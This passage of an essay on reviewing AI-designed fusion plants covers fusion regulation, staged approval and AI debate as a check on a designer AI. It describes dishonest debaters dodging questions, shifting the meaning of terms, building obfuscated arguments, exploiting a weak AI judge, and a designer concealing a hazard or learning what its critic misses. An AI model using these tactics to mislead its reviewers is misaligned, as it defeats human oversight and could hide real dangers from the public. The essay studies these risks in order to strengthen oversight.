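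The NRC's rejection of an application with obvious gaps is a weaker precedent for an AI designer, which would probably answer every question and could do so within minutes. Reviewers may find it much harder to reject an application that looks complete but that nobody has been able to check.

### The rules for fusion plants

American regulators are preparing to start from the hazards of fusion rather than from a standard machine. The NRC's *Fusion Machine* lists three options that the agency's staff proposed in 2023. One would have treated fusion plants much like fission reactors, but the commissioners chose to extend the rules for radioactive materials. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Proposes Regulatory Framework for Fusion* (2026) names the main hazards as tritium, structures that neutrons have made radioactive, and radioactive dust, and says existing licence holders already manage similar risks.

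According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Crafts Regulations for Sci-Fi Fusion Energy Machines*, the rule proposed in February 2026 would require applicants to explain how they will keep an inventory of radioactive material and to calculate the largest dose that someone off site could receive. If that dose could exceed 1 rem, about three times what an average American gets from natural sources in a year, they would need an emergency plan to protect the public.

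Both requirements would apply whatever the plant's parts are called. But an applicant's dose calculation depends on which accidents the applicant has considered. The calculation should include a lithium fire because the fire could release tritium, but someone has to recognise that risk first.

The comment period closed in May 2026. The underlying rules may also change, as Morgan Lewis reports that the agency proposed separate amendments to its radioactive materials rules on 18 May. State governments will do much of the licensing, and Breakthrough Institute's *The Fusion Framework* supports the approach as a near-term solution. A state office might have few people who could analyse a plant unlike any other.

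Britain has made a similar choice. Under the Energy Act 2023, a fusion plant doesn't need the nuclear site licence that a fission plant needs. The Health and Safety Executive and the environmental regulators oversee it instead.

### What whole-plant tests can miss

Starting from losses leads people to ask a wider range of questions. Wentworth's imaginary inventor never asked whether the garage generator could become a bomb, but might have asked after listing the ways it could get people killed. But identifying a hazard such as "the plant releases radioactive material" doesn't show how a new metal lattice might crack, so reviewers still have to imagine that or see it happen.

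Tests of the running plant will reveal some of what reviewers failed to imagine, but only under the conditions they try. A fusion power plant is especially hard to test this way because its plasma gets much of its heat from its own fusion reactions at full power and hardly any at low power. A plant could run as expected for months at low power and then behave differently when its power is raised.

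A few years of smooth running cannot prove that serious accidents are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a plant has less than a one in 10,000 chance of a major accident each year, operators would need about 30,000 years of operation without one.

Deliberately testing a plant under extreme conditions can be dangerous. The Chernobyl disaster began during a test of whether the turbine could keep the cooling pumps running. Bedford and Cooke describe how some pumps slowed, the water in the core began to boil, and the boiling increased the reactor's power faster than the control systems could respond.

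Also, nobody can test a whole plant until it is built. By then the owners may have spent billions, and regulators will be under pressure to approve it. Reviewers can answer questions about the drawings much more cheaply, so they should do as much of the work on fault trees and energy totals as they can before construction starts.

### Refusing approval, or giving it in stages

If reviewers can't produce an independent account of the parts near the plasma, they could approve the plant in stages and limit how much harm each stage can do. One possible sequence is:

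| Stage | What reviewers measure | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets only, at half current | Where the stored energy goes when the coils shut down | Forces and heating at full current |
| Plasma without added tritium | Heat, control, unexpected couplings | Breeding, and most damage from neutrons |
| A few grams of tritium | Losses into the walls, leaks off site | Self-heating at full power |
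| Rising power and tritium stock | Tritium and heat balances at each step | Ageing, and rare combinations of faults |

The early stages are much safer than full operation. Magnetic energy, for instance, grows with the square of the current, so a 50-gigajoule system stores only 12.5 gigajoules at half current. At each step, reviewers also learn something that didn't come from the AI's documents.

Reviewers should write down beforehand which findings would stop the plant from moving to the next stage, such as a heat loss that nobody can explain or more missing tritium than the walls could plausibly hold. If they wait until one occurs, the AI will be able to give a convincing reason why it doesn't matter.

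Staging works badly for hazards that appear suddenly and do most of their harm the first time. If reviewers can neither rule out such a hazard nor limit its effects, they should refuse approval. If the plant was safe, refusal deprives people of clean electricity. A regulator that refused everything unfamiliar would also have stopped the first conventional tokamak.

A designer can also reapply after a refusal. The NRC took 22 months to reject Oklo's first application, and an AI could submit a revised design the morning after being refused. Reviewers would need to limit how often it can resubmit, or they could spend all their time on new versions of one plant.

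Reviewers could also ask for a plant that is easier to check. The physicists who worked with Urania gave up half the sensitivity of one detector to get a version they could explain. A fusion plant that produces 10% less electricity but has separate coils, pipes and blankets may be better than one with a single lattice that only the AI can explain.

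## Can other AI systems supply an independent breakdown?

A second AI system could do the blind team's job far faster than people. Reviewers would give it the drawings without the designer's names for the parts and ask it to produce its own breakdown of the plant. They could also have AI systems debate before a human judge whether the designer's breakdown hides a hazard. Both ideas depend on the second system noticing things the designer missed or left out, which is less likely if the two learned from the same material.

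### A second AI with unlabelled drawings

The second AI would work from the same files as the blind team and return its own breakdown into subsystems, with a list of the couplings it flags as concerns. If the designer puts the lithium and the water in separate subsystems and the second AI groups them because they react, an engineer can check the chemistry without adopting either breakdown.

An AI can also divide the same plant many times. In the toy example with twenty subsystems, a hundred random breakdowns would have a 99% chance of putting the dangerous pair together at least once. But an AI may make much the same choices each time, so the real chance could be a lot lower.

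A language model may also identify familiar parts that a design doesn't have. When Claude proposed a particle detector, it used the standard subsystems. A similar model might divide a single metal lattice into "magnets", "cooling" and "blanket" because fusion plants usually have those. Reviewers should therefore ask the model which elements fit poorly into the subsystems it has named.

Reviewers learn something from a second AI's agreement with the designer's breakdown only if the second AI could have disagreed. Suppose the designer and the second AI each miss one hazard in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same hazard in one case out of a hundred. If the second AI misses 60% of the hazards that the designer missed, that rises to six in a hundred.

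### How a debate works

In AI debate, two systems defend opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. A judge who cannot check a whole answer may still be able to check the small point that decides the dispute.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), tested the idea with people playing the AI systems. They used tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. In each round, both debaters give an argument of two to four claims and object to parts of the other's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and the next round deals with one of the challenged objections. The judge decides the last, narrowest point, and whoever wins it wins the debate.

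In a plant review, a critic might say that the part the designer calls "structural support" carries water next to lithium. The designer replies that a double wall separates them. The critic objects that the second wall stops short of one weld. The judge then only has to check one drawing to see whether the wall covers that weld.

Debates without these rules didn't work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points. They often broke the problem down wrongly and then made claims that were each true, much as a designer could with accurate but unhelpful labels. Honest debaters did worse when they could only attack the dishonest side's argument, so Barnes and colleagues changed the rules to make both sides present their own. A critic in a plant review should likewise present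 its own breakdown, and the second AI's blind breakdown would be enough.

### Terms that change their meaning

The stricter rules exposed another problem. A dishonest debater could use a vague term and later claim to have meant whatever was most convenient.

Suppose the designer says "boundary conditioning" cannot overheat the lithium. The critic points out that one of its fourteen elements, element nine, warms a lithium pipe. The designer replies that it meant only the elements that shape the magnetic field. When the critic asks what controls element nine's temperature, the designer says boundary conditioning does.

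Barnes and colleagues dealt with this through cross-examination. The organisers save a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question that copy later. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the dispute has moved to, so it can't tell which meaning would help. The critic could ask several copies of the designer whether boundary conditioning includes element nine. If the answers agree, the designer has committed itself to one meaning, and if they conflict, the critic quotes them to the judge.

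Reviewers can question several copies of the AI designer separately and compare their definitions, which they couldn't do with a human. But this only catches inconsistency, so a designer that gives the same false definition every time will pass.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano reported a harder problem in *Debate update* (2020). A dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, though neither can find the mistake. They call this an obfuscated argument.

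Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime although nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't say which, because that would help to factor the number, and nobody can do that. If the dishonest debater splits each claim again, the honest one still can't say which part is false.

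A plant designer could do the same without meaning to. Suppose the critic works out that 10 of the 50 gigajoules in the magnets are missing from the designer's account of a shutdown. The designer supports its account with 1,000 detailed claims about where the heat goes, and one of them is false. A judge who checks 20 of the claims at random has a 2% chance of finding the false one.

The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest and dishonest ones look similar. Barnes and Christiano show two honest arguments about physics questions with around 30 steps each, although they had worked out less than half of each one. A dishonest critic could claim there must be a mistake somewhere in either one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is still small enough to search for mistakes, or robust enough that it would take many mistakes to make it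 wrong.

The missing gigajoules are an easier case than most, because the energy total is a short argument that the judge can follow. It shows that the designer's account is wrong even if nobody can locate the error. Critics should look for totals like this before they examine the details.

### What prover-estimator debate proves

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to pick a claim where the estimator is wrong and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one simple enough for a human to judge.

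If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can locate, the estimator can slightly lower its probability for every claim. The prover can't show that any one probability is unreasonable, so the prover gains almost nothing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's, even if the prover's argument is unstable and obfuscated. The computation needed rises steeply with the number of claims at each step, so each step can have only a few. The estimator's guarantee is an average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular plant wrong.

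An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts leave only a small doubt about its conclusion. If each claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε,

where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is. The claims' errors may be related in any way. Suppose each claim has up to a 1% chance of being wrong:

| Argument | ρ | Highest chance that the conclusion is wrong |
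|---|---|---|
| Three measurements agree, and the majority decides | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| Two-thirds of many studies agree, and the majority decides | 4 | 4% |
| All of 20 claims must be true | 20 | 20% |
| All of 1,000 claims must be true | 1,000 | 100% |

Many arguments for a plant's safety resemble the last row, because one dangerous coupling is enough to cause an accident. Backup barriers help less than an engineer might expect. If a plant has 1,000 hazards with three barriers against each, ρ is still 1,000, because all three barriers against one hazard might fail for the same reason.

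An honest designer with only an unstable argument will lose the debate. That errs on the side of safety, but it could lead reviewers to reject a good plant. The designer would do better with a few broad claims that several measurements support, for example that the site holds too little tritium in total to endanger anyone outside the fence.

### A simpler debate, and what it takes for granted

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger result with simpler rules. The designer breaks its claim into smaller ones and answers each. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive. Otherwise it picks one of the smaller claims at random, with probabilities that depend on the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that claim.

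If the original claim is false, the critic has at least a 1 in ρ chance of picking a false claim at each step. With ρ = 4 and three steps, the critic exposes the designer in at least one debate in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. With 99 claims at each step, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no other debate that uses human judgment only by asking people questions could do much better.

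However, everyone has to agree beforehand on the rule that connects the smaller claims to the conclusion, and people have to be able to verify that rule. For a plant, the rule might be that it is safe if none of 500 listed couplings is dangerous. This rule holds only if the list is complete, which the debate can't establish. The proof therefore doesn't help reviewers check that the list is complete, which is the part of the review that a new kind of design makes hardest.

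The theory is also young. An earlier version of the prover-estimator paper had an error in its main theorem, which a later version corrected by changing the definition of stability. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that such theories should focus on what an AI has learned rather than how much computing power it is assumed to have. That matters for a new kind of plant, because an AI that is good at spotting faults in tokamaks may have learned patterns that don't apply to the new design.

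### Can a human judge follow the argument?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. People without expertise chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes wrong, accuracy didn't improve.

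This is encouraging, but guessing would be right half the time. The researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief, which helps explain the low starting figure. Groups did better, reaching 65.3% with a weighted vote. Barnes and colleagues had aimed for more than 90%, which is closer to what a safety review would need.

Replacing the human judge with a weaker AI gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also mention a project in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes.

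The judges in this experiment at least knew what the questions meant. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts often know something for reasons a layperson can't follow, because the experts have better concepts and have learned from experience to trust them. An argument made without those concepts may become so long that even the expert can't find a mistake in it. If two AI systems argue about "boundary conditioning", a human judge could be in the layperson's position.

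The judge can follow such a dispute if it ends in a question about something ordinary, such as a temperature. A test rig could answer "Does element nine heat the lithium pipe above 200°C when the coolant stops?", but not "Is the boundary still conditioned?" unless someone has defined "conditioned" in physical quantities. The judge could require each side to restate its final claim without invented terms. If the designer can't, the judge should treat the claim as unproven.

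### Programs that failed together

Engineers tried to make systems safer with independent designs long before AI. One method is to have several teams write the same program separately, then choose the output by vote. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

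Yet two or more versions failed together on 1,255 of the cases. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened about 130 times. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

The students made mistakes in the same places without copying one another, because some parts of the problem were harder than others. Several, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but fails when a computer rounds the numbers. Similarly, two AI systems with no contact could both miss the drain valve because it is easy to overlook.

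There are additional reasons why AI systems might fail together. Bowkis and colleagues point out that they may share training data and methods, and copies of one model share everything. Ten favourable reports from such systems may all rest on one mistaken assumption, and anyone who counts them as separate evidence will be much too confident. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing forms of debate don't properly handle evidence related in this way.

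*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and others, measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, random mistakes would match a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the more accurate models tended to make similar errors even across companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would show some of this pattern too. The questions were also multiple-choice, and answering them is very different from noticing what a list of parts leaves out.

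### What AI reviewers find and miss

Studies of scientific peer review come closer to that task. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some from the journals' human reviewers and some from three AI models. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI models' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised.

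The points raised by two AI reviewers also overlapped more than those raised by two human reviewers (21% versus 3%). Part of the difference could come from the instructions, which limited each AI to five points and may have led them all to the most obvious ones. Overlap also doesn't show that reviewers share errors, since two may agree because both are right. But a second AI would probably add fewer new points than a second person.

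Most of the AI models' incorrect points came from not knowing the usual methods of a narrow field, losing track of material spread over many files, or exaggerating minor faults. A novel plant would have thousands of files and no usual methods.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and student reviews of 72 data analyses from a university statistics course. The AI reviewers were good at finding code that ran without an error message but calculated the wrong thing. Such mistakes included an epidemic model that counted recoveries instead of new infections and an analysis that ran on simulated data instead of real data.

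Human reviewers raised 271 issues that all four AI reviewers missed. More than half concerned what a result meant or whether the argument was coherent. The four were copies of one model with different instructions, such as a checklist or a step in which the AI challenged its own findings. The instructions changed which faults each copy noticed, but made no clear difference to how many of the human reviewers' points it found. An AI did most of the matching between reviews, and in a sample the researchers checked, about 7% of the matches were wrong.

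For a plant, this suggests giving AI reviewers the simulation code and the long lists of couplings, where an unnoticed mistake could hide a hazard. People should spend more of their time checking whether the designer's conclusions follow from its evidence. Neither study involved hardware, so engineers would need to test this division of work.

### Making the second system more independent

Changing the instructions is the cheapest way to get a second opinion, and probably the weakest. Reviewers can do more by changing what the system learned, what it sees and whom it talks to:

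| What to change | How | What the systems may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Use a different developer, different data and, if possible, a different kind of AI | Public documents, and the hard parts of the problem |
| Inputs | Use builders' files, scans of finished parts and a separate simulation | Effects that nobody has thought to simulate |
| Contact | Record the breakdown before the system sees the designer's documents or arguments | Habits from similar training |

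A model from a different developer may not supply an independent breakdown, because most language models learn from much of the same public text. An optimiser that works directly on a physical simulation would differ more, as Urania's strange detectors differed from Claude's ordinary one, but its results might be harder to understand.

Different training won't help much if both systems rely on the designer's simulation.

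A debate puts the two systems in contact, so the second system should submit its breakdown before the debate starts. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even honest debaters can disclose unwanted information in the transcript. A designer that reads its critic's arguments could also learn what the critic tends to miss and use that in its next submission.

If the designer is hiding the drain valve, a differently trained system is at a disadvantage because it would have to discover the valve for itself. A copy of the designer may already know about the valve, and could expose it if developers reward the copy for winning a debate. But if the designer has forgotten the valve, its copy probably has too. Reviewers who don't know which problem they face should use both kinds of system.

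Reviewers can also measure how independent a second AI is from the designer AI. They could collect designs with known hazards that the designer AI overlooked and give them to the second AI without labels. If the second AI normally finds 80% of hazards but only 30% of these, the two systems tend to miss the same hazards, and reviewers should give little weight to their agreement. The test can include only known hazards, so two systems that do well on it could still both miss one that nobody has identified.
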